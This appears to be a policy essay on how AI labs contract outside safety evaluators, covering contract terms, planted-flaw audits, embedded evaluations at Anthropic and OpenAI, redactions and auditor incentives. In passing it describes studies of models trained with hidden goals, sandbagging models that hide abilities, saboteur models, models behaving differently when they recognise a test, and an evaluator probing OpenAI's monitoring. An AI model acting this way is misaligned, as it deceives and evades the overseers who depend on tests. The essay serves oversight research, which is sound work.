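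A lazy evaluator could abuse such a clause by giving up early and blaming the model. To make this harder, the evaluator could register its plan before it receives the model, so that the lab knows how much work to expect, and keep logs that a second evaluator can inspect.

The contract should also set the price of further experiments in advance. An evaluator that has spent a month finding out why a test doesn't work knows more about the problem than any rival, so it can charge more to continue. Clients face the same problem when they buy contract changes from their accounts payable provider. The lab also needs to decide beforehand what it will do with the model while those experiments run, because the danger may still exist if the test couldn't measure it.

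### Terms worth enforcing

A lab can check much of an evaluator's work even when it can't check the conclusion. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU have now written down some of what a lab can check. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute, announced this guidance, the group's first for outside evaluators.

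The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators keep full logs of what a model received and produced, along with the exact model version and settings. They should repeat each question several times and report how uncertain the result is. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because otherwise they may only be measuring how well they tuned the prompts. When another AI model grades the answers, people should check a sample of its grades.

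A lab could put most of this into a statement of work. It could sensibly attach money to only some of the terms, because attaching money to the others would encourage the wrong behaviour.

| Term | How the lab can check it | What happens if payment depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Turnaround | Look at the delivery date | Reports arrive on time, though a short deadline produces shallow work |
| Coverage | Compare the logs with the agreed risks, languages and model versions | The provider tests everything on the list, but has little reason to look beyond it |
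| Logs | Inspect a sample | The lab or another evaluator can reconstruct what the provider did |
| Reproducibility | Repeat a sample of the tests | Careless mistakes become expensive |
| Staff skill | Check who did the work and what they have done before | The provider can't quietly replace experts with trainees |
| Number of flaws found | Count them | Testers look for easy flaws and split one flaw into several |
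| Pass rate | Count the passes | The provider gains by making its tests easier |

Because a model's answers vary, the lab's contract should define reproducibility as a similar rate of failure on a second run, not identical answers. An attack that works once in 50 attempts is still a real finding. If the contract rejected every attack that failed on the second try, testers would stop reporting attacks that rarely work.

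Paying for each flaw has some merit when the job is to attack a filter, because a successful attack proves that there is a flaw. But at $1,000 a flaw, a tester who finds 20 variations on a known trick in a week would earn $20,000, while one who spends a month uncovering a model's tendency to sabotage code would earn $1,000. The lab could pay more for serious flaws, but then it and the tester would have to agree on which flaws are serious, and the lab would save money by playing them down.

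Few labs would openly pay an evaluator a bonus for a pass, but a contract can create the same incentive through less obvious measures, such as a client satisfaction score or a target for how often the evaluator agrees with the lab's own results. An evaluator that never disagreed with the lab would do very well on both measures while adding nothing to the lab's own testing.

The institutes' guidance mainly covers automated tests of capability. It leaves out red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, and problems specific to testing agents, so written standards are most developed for the part of the work most like processing invoices. Even for that part, the guidance only partly addresses evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It tells evaluators to report any output in which a model suspects a test, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning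 it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, even when they never mention being tested.

### Planting flaws to test the evaluator

All the enforceable terms measure how the evaluator works. To measure whether it finds anything, someone can hide a flaw in a model and see whether the evaluator discovers it. This is probably the best answer to the problem of the clean report, because whoever hid the flaw knows that the report should include it.

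In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it without telling them the goal. Three teams succeeded (Marks et al., *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). In a follow-up, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. A single agent solved it 13% of the time under realistic conditions, and combining the findings of many agents raised that to 42%.

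Whether the agents won depended largely on having tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data. Evaluators working through an API usually have neither, so an evaluator might fail a planted-flaw test because the lab withheld access. A fair contract would give the evaluator the same access during the test as it has in its real work.

Later experiments used more models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country. An AI investigator examined each model and could make ten guesses. It identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best additional tool. Its success rate varied greatly with how the flaw was trained into the model. A service level such as "find 80% of planted flaws" would therefore mean little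 unless the contract also specified how hard the flaws were to find.

Evaluators can also raise false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers examined five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. After 160 person-hours, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two that were hiding abilities and wrongly flagged the other three. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. This was one team facing models that other researchers had deliberately trained to fool it, so the result isn't a general success rate. But it shows why a planted-flaw test must include clean models, since without them an evaluator who declared every model dangerous would get a perfect score.

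The most encouraging result comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher then identified all five models correctly within two hours.

The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in the transcripts but was lost when the software averaged and summarised thousands of them. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A provider that cut costs by removing the human reader, as in the earlier example, would have missed these two saboteurs while still delivering a complete set of scores. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the audit passed a fairly easy test.

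A few planted flaws aren't enough to rank evaluators. Suppose a good evaluator finds 90% of them and a poor one finds 50%. With five planted flaws and a pass mark of four, the good evaluator passes 92% of the time, but the poor one still passes 19% of the time. With 20 flaws and a pass mark of 15, the figures are 99% and 2%. That would make a useful service level, but someone would have to prepare 20 flawed models, plus some clean ones. They would also have to keep making new ones, because human auditors who have learned the answers can't take the same test again.

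Planting flaws in transcripts tests a provider with less effort. Suppose a provider has to review 2,000 transcripts of a model's work, and the lab secretly adds 20 that contain misbehaviour. The provider catches 16 of these and also reports eight real problems. If it catches real problems at the same 80% rate, there were probably about ten, and it missed about two. This estimate will be too optimistic if the real problems are harder to spot than the planted ones, which they may well be.

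Medical laboratories have long faced tests of this sort, known as proficiency testing. An outside organiser sends many laboratories samples whose contents it knows, then compares their answers. In the US, a laboratory that keeps failing on a particular test can lose the right to perform it. Laboratories must treat the samples as they would a patient's, but staff often know which ones came from the organiser and may take more care with them. An evaluator that knew which model contained the planted flaw could also take more care with it, so the AI lab should hide the exercise among the evaluator's normal assignments.

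The comparison has limits. Cholesterol will be the same substance next year, and an organiser can cheaply divide one batch of blood among hundreds of laboratories. But the next AI model's worst flaw may be one that nobody has thought of planting in a test. So if an evaluator misses a model that sabotages its work in obvious ways, that is good evidence that the evaluator is incompetent, but catching one is much weaker evidence that it would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

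The lab is usually the only organisation able to plant flaws in its own frontier model, because doing so requires retraining it. But if the lab also chose the flaws, it could make a favoured evaluator look good by picking easy ones, or discredit an awkward evaluator by picking ones that are nearly impossible to find. A government institute or a rival evaluator could instead choose the flaws, keep the answers and supervise the lab while it does the training. The lab would have to let that outsider into its training process, which is more access than most evaluators get.

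## What labs let evaluators see, finish and publish

Outside evaluators need a lab's permission for almost anything they want to do with a frontier model, including planting flaws in it. The lab decides which version they test, how long the test lasts, which employees answer questions and how much of the report becomes public. The lab, as the client, is often the reason a safety evaluation falls short, whereas the provider is usually at fault when an outsourced service goes wrong.

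### When the client holds up the work

Suppose the manufacturer's managers go on holiday in August without approving their invoices, and the payables provider pays only 91% on time instead of the required 98%. The provider would normally owe a service credit, but outsourcing contracts usually let it avoid the credit to the extent that the manufacturer caused the delay, provided the provider warned the manufacturer promptly and kept working on whatever it could. A provider that ignores this procedure may lose the excuse, as IBM did in Indiana when it blamed a recession and floods.

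Excusing a contractor for delays its client causes works for invoices because the manufacturer suffers from its own slowness. It pays the full fee and its suppliers are still angry, so someone will probably approve the invoices next August. A lab that is slow to hand over a model may instead get a milder report and launch on time. Excusing the evaluator is fair, but the people who rely on the report still get a weak test, and they need to know that the lab weakened it.

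The simplest limit labs place on evaluators is time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before release. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. METR said it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple agent set-ups, and that more effort could produce higher scores.

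A rushed capability test usually underrates the model, because evaluators need time to work out which tools and instructions bring out its best performance. The lab sets the deadline and also benefits if the model looks less dangerous than it is.

A contract could start the evaluator's testing period only when the lab has handed over everything it promised. Suppose the evaluator has 20 working days, and the lab delivers the version without safeguards on day 12. An ordinary outsourcing clause would push back the evaluator's deadline. But if the lab still launches on the original date, the public will be relying on only eight days of work with that version. The contract would also have to make the lab postpone the launch, or let the evaluator disclose the shortened testing time on the first page of its report.

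### What the 2026 agreements allow

The embedded arrangements of 2026 give evaluators weeks or months to work. Evaluators and labs have published many of the terms, which differ considerably between arrangements.

| Arrangement | Scale | What the evaluator can use | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | Eleven weeks; the equivalent of two and a half full-time people | Benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, a private risk report and interviews | Its conclusions, without any non-public information that Anthropic removes |
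| METR at Anthropic, announced in October | Six people | Internal tools and systems, on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk team | Its risk analysis, without certain sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and approved employees | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
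| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts | One report, covering released models only and subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | One training run in the first phase | Checkpoints, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records | Its own findings, subject to redaction of confidential information |
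| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

Anthropic's October arrangement with METR is the most generous. METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

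Anthropic gives its other evaluators, including the outsourcing firm Accenture, less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives the nonprofit. In September, Accenture was promised access comparable to an employee's, and it may get it later.

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and METR set their scope differently. Apollo will test four claims that are specific enough to disprove: that training didn't encourage the model to subvert its developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the model's reasoning would reveal it.

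METR's first assessment will cover OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI picked the run, but METR can set its own priorities within it. This is a sensible way to write a contract for open-ended work, because the two sides can agree on what to examine without predicting the problems. But METR can't switch to a smaller run that looks more suspicious unless OpenAI agrees.

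METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed that METR will again test OpenAI's monitoring, which it tried to get past in an earlier exercise.

Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to debug training runs and make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. It may be very useful, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent check.

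OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Outsourcing clients often have a similar right, and a lab has good reason to vet people who might get access to its model weights. But "conflict of interest" is vague enough that OpenAI could use it to reject a researcher who had criticised the company, and so get a friendlier examiner. Requiring written reasons for each rejection would make this harder to do quietly.

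Apollo's agreement also restricts which OpenAI employees its staff can talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved approaches them, Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish anything it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that somebody switched off a monitor for a week in October. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it can't see those records, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

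The confirmation rule is defensible, because engineers misremember things and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because someone who wants to report a problem with their own manager is unlikely to do it if OpenAI hears about the conversation first.

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. This removes much of the public value of working inside the lab. If Transluce found in December that an unreleased model behaved like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, it would have to leave that out of its public report.

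Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard because the committee oversees the company and could press its executives for an explanation. But it works only if the committee acts, and outsiders would have trouble finding out whether it did.

If Transluce objects to a refusal or a redaction, it first goes to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee, though it can also go directly to the committee. Outsourcing contracts have similar steps for escalating disputes, but the last is usually a judge or an arbitrator from outside both companies, while Transluce's last step is part of OpenAI's own governance.

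Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can also explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request removals simply because a finding is unfavorable.

That last distinction may be hard to apply. For example, Apollo might find that one of OpenAI's training methods rewards models for hiding their mistakes. The finding would be unfavorable, but the details of the method would be a trade secret. OpenAI could fairly ask Apollo to remove those details, and readers would then know about the problem but be unable to judge how serious it was. With the right to disclose limits, Apollo could at least tell them that something was missing.

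### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best test so far of how much an evaluator can achieve under terms like these. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities could improve faster than anyone can check them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Anthropic also gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

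Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders normally see only launch dates, so they can't tell how long a model has been helping to build the next one. METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of them.

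Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025. For example, a ratio of 1.9 would mean that scores rising by 10 points a year before that date rose by 19 points a year after it.

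| How METR made the estimate | New rate compared with the old rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval in the main analysis covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second range is wider because it also covers uncertainty about which models to include and how to treat task difficulty. METR said the lower figure of 1.4 may have arisen because the analysis using only Anthropic's models understated the company's earlier performance, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

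METR then had to work out how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring was another possible cause, and one researcher called it probably the biggest factor. A second researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but was unsure of both that share and the size of the speed-up. On a simple reading, AI added 0.8 times the old rate if the rate has doubled, but only about 0.24 times the old rate if the rate has risen to 1.3 times what it was. The uncertainty about the size of the speed-up therefore matters more than the precise share.

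In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's workplace messaging system, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and interviews and internal records helped it avoid mistaking the figure for the company's overall speedup. Someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait a week for a training run to finish, so personal speed is a poor measure of how quickly the company produces better models.

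METR's access also let it see a difference between Anthropic's public and private reports. The public report in August said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

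The public statement gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's own analysis supported, though it wasn't false. An evaluator testing the model through an API could not have discovered this discrepancy. METR was able to publish it even though Anthropic had the right to redact the report, so that right didn't let Anthropic withhold everything embarrassing.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

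METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and marked where a missing item had affected a conclusion. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

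METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, saw drafts with and without the redactions, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. In its review of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again saw the unredacted version and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark where private evidence had influenced its view.

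Private access hadn't made METR uncritical either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research and concluded that the company's evidence didn't support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other, newer evidence. It published its original review alongside one covering the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had changed after the company responded.

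In those reviews, METR checked Anthropic's argument, including whatever the public couldn't see. In November, METR made its own argument, and Anthropic removed much of the material supporting it. Nobody outside the two organisations could check METR's report as METR had checked Anthropic's.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

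Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. The company's head of UK and Ireland replied a week later in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

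Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding evidence. The company had called for the industry to slow down, and publishing a guide to faster AI research would speed it up. Even a number might help a rival if it showed which of several approaches had worked. But the company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that was merely embarrassing, and readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence would help a competitor.

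The reason is also a much stronger argument against publication than against confidential review. Anthropic could show the full report to a second qualified reader, who would then say publicly whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice, since Anthropic already works with it on model safety and security. A second reader would add some risk of a leak, but much less risk than publication would, and Parliament would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

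Before METR's report appeared, Ajeya Cotra made a more general argument for openness in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra objects that people are talking about auditing safety claims before anyone knows how to measure the risk. There is no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on alignment benchmarks because training taught it to game them. Publishing the evidence would let other researchers argue about what it means and gradually develop standards.

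Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) puts more weight on structured claims. Labs would state their beliefs about safety, and evaluators would try to verify or disprove them and report publicly. Apollo warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings barely influence the lab's decisions.

The two proposals can work together, but they suit different questions. If a lab claims that it monitors all its internal agents, an evaluator can check the records, and most readers will only need the answer. But competent people can disagree about how much AI is speeding up research even when they see the same evidence, and METR's team wasn't unanimous. In a case like that, redacting the evidence removes much of the report's value to readers.

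### OpenAI's promise and its pilots

Sam Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the pilots fall well short of it. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that Slack would show evaluators what staff say to one another.

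Evaluators who can read only the documents they ask for have to know that those documents exist. Suppose OpenAI officially records that engineers fixed a monitoring problem in a day, but the engineers' messages to each other show that the fix failed twice. An employee might come across those messages by accident, but an evaluator with a list of approved documents probably wouldn't think to ask for them.

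Slack would also contain medical details, complaints about colleagues and plans for unrelated products, so OpenAI has reasons to hesitate even if it isn't hiding danger. It could open only the channels used for safety, training and monitoring, but OpenAI would then decide which channels those are.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

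Both sides can be right, because an outsider who can examine unreleased checkpoints and read raw chains of thought has far more access than most testers had in 2025 but far less than an employee has. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its White House commitments and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

In September Apollo Research argued that meaningful external testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The pilot it accepted in November falls short of that, with approved contacts and limits on what Apollo could publish, and Apollo described it as a step "towards" embedded evaluation. This is a reasonable compromise for an organisation that wants to learn how the work is done, but it would be less reasonable if the same terms were still in place after several rounds.

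Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Whether OpenAI then removes some of these limits will be better evidence of its intentions than its statements about the pilots.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also have to feel able to talk to evaluators. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

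The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

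Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the company's policies said. A lab can legitimately fire someone for sending secrets to an outsider, even one it works with. The case would be very different if the researchers had told METR things it needed to know and OpenAI had disliked the result.

But the effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who was right. An engineer at OpenAI now knows that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved talking to an evaluator. If METR asks that engineer about a failed safeguard, the safe choice is to say very little.

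OpenAI's list of approved contacts is easier to justify than its critics acknowledge, because employees on the list know that the company has authorised them to talk. However, the list protects only the people OpenAI has chosen, who may not be the ones with something to report.

A contract could protect more people by allowing any employee to answer an evaluator's questions about the agreed subject and barring the lab from punishing honest answers. It could still forbid sharing model weights, passwords or unrelated trade secrets. An independent person, rather than the employee's manager, could decide whether someone had broken the rule. Ordinary outsourcing contracts rarely need such a clause, because a clerk is unlikely to be fired for telling the payroll provider that the records are wrong.

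### Describing access in a common form

At present, readers have to work through each agreement to find out what "deep access" or "employee-like" means. A January 2026 paper by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed a shorter description. It considers separately how an evaluator can use the model, what the lab tells it about the model, and how long it has. It then defines three access levels (ALs):

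| Level | Use of the model | Information from the lab |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator gets some deeper access, but not everything inside the model | Substantial |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings | Comprehensive |

These levels differ from the AI Assurance Levels in Brundage and colleagues' audit plan, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. An incompetent evaluator with AL3 access could still produce a worthless report. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's new access at Anthropic, saying that the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

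A common scale for access would make some vague promises easier to check. The EU's Code of Practice, for example, calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. A regulator could say that a test for help with biological weapons needs at least AL2, and a lab that offered only AL1 would have to explain why.

The 2026 agreements don't fit neatly on the scale, though, because the paper's levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, where the model itself is the main thing to examine. In its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR got a great deal of information but no use of the unreleased models. AL1 would understate what METR learned, and AL3 would suggest that it had examined the models' internals. METR was studying the company more than any one model, so its report needed to describe its access to information separately from its access to models.

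The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers the minimum conditions under which evaluators work. Transluce will use it in its final report to document its conditions at OpenAI. Transluce has already disclosed that OpenAI approved the staff, decided on requests for more access, and barred results about internal-only models. Readers who know these terms can judge the report much better than those who know only that Transluce spent six weeks there.

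Documenting poor conditions doesn't improve them. Labs will have to meet minimum conditions only if evaluators refuse to work without them, which is hard in a small field where each evaluator wants to show what it can do. If Transluce turned down a pilot because of the rule on internal-only models, OpenAI could offer the place to an evaluator that accepted the rule. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all insisted on the same minimum. Governments could help by accepting only evaluations that met it, since a lab would then gain little from finding an evaluator willing to accept less.

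## Who pays the evaluator and whether payment changes the findings

An evaluator can refuse poor terms more easily if it doesn't need the lab's money. In ordinary outsourcing, the client's power to choose, pay and replace its provider does no harm, because the client itself suffers if the work is bad.

A lab that hires an evaluator has the same powers as an outsourcing client, but legislators, customers and the public also rely on the report. The lab may want accurate findings while it is fixing a model, but reassuring ones when it is about to launch. An evaluator that wants another contract then has a reason to be reassuring, and the people it misleads can't dismiss it. This can happen without a bribe if the evaluator notices which of its competitors get hired again.

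### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an auditor the plant chooses and pays. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed these rules for about half of a group of plants.

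The old system had sensible safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while taking and testing the required samples cost about $800 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples.

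The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. A control group of 240 plants kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
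- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter got $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at control plants, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under both sets of rules.

| Rules | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | Gap |
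|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | About 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| All four changes | About 67% | About 62% | 5 points |

The changes therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Dishonest auditors tended to invent readings just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Even under the new rules, 39% of auditors' readings for boiler dust fell in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

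Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The share of readings they reported as within the limit was 18 percentage points lower at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons for thinking those readings were genuine.

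### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test each change separately and get useful answers.

The evidence about the accuracy bonus is weaker. When the bonus began, the pollution levels that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while those at control plants stayed flat. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else could have changed at the same time. The bonus also can't explain the whole effect, since auditors were already reporting more pollution at reformed plants in the first year, before the bonus began.

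There is also tentative evidence that the repeat visits helped. After the colleges visited an audit firm's control plants, the firm reported more accurately at other control plants, presumably because it realised that someone might check.

The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency even when someone occasionally checks its work. If nobody checks, an auditor on a generous flat fee can skip the sampling and keep the money. An auditor assigned at random will still cut corners if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an honest audit. The flat fee is the part least likely to work if a lab adopts it alone.

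### From factories to frontier labs

The old Gujarat system had certification, rotation and the threat of losing a licence, which are all common proposals for AI auditors. These measures didn't stop widespread false reporting while plants chose and paid their auditors. This is a good reason to doubt that licensing alone would keep AI evaluators honest.

The 80% figure from Gujarat won't carry over to AI evaluation. Many Gujarat auditors were apparently making up numbers, and there's no comparable evidence that AI evaluators do so. METR, for example, has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. A commercial evaluator is more likely to choose an easier test or describe a worrying result mildly than to make up numbers, and payment reform might reduce that behavior by much more or much less than 80%.

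A chimney's emissions are also easier to check than a model's safety. An engineering college can measure the same pollutant in the same place ten days later. A second evaluator can similarly rerun a fixed test suite, but two competent, careful teams can disagree about whether a model is scheming. A bonus for accuracy would therefore suit only repeatable tests, and perhaps tests with planted flaws.

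In Gujarat, truthful reports also went to a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. A more truthful report about a frontier model might change little if nobody who reads it can penalise the lab.

AI evaluators depend more on each client than Gujarat's auditors did, because there are so few labs. An auditor who upset one textile plant could find another, but an evaluator that upsets one of five labs may lose a fifth of its market.

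There are too few labs to repeat the Gujarat experiment by giving half of them the new rules, but researchers could randomise individual tests. If five labs each released four models a year and each model had six kinds of test, there would be 120 tests to assign each year. A pool could choose and pay the evaluator for a random half of these, and the lab could do so for the rest. Researchers could then see whether the same evaluator reported differently under the two arrangements, as the audit firms in Gujarat did.

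Someone with authority would have to run such a trial. In Gujarat, the regulator approved the changes and joined the study team. 3ie, which helped fund the study, lists this involvement in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* among the factors that helped turn the findings into policy.

### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit rating agencies are a less controlled but much larger example. An agency such as Moody's judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The company or bank selling the bond usually pays for the rating, and investors rely on it.

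Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled risky mortgages into securities and wanted the top rating, AAA. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that didn't get an AAA from one rating agency could go to another. Many of these securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed. That history alone doesn't prove that the fees banks paid the agencies caused the bad ratings. The agencies could have misjudged house prices. Many investors who received no such fees misjudged them too.

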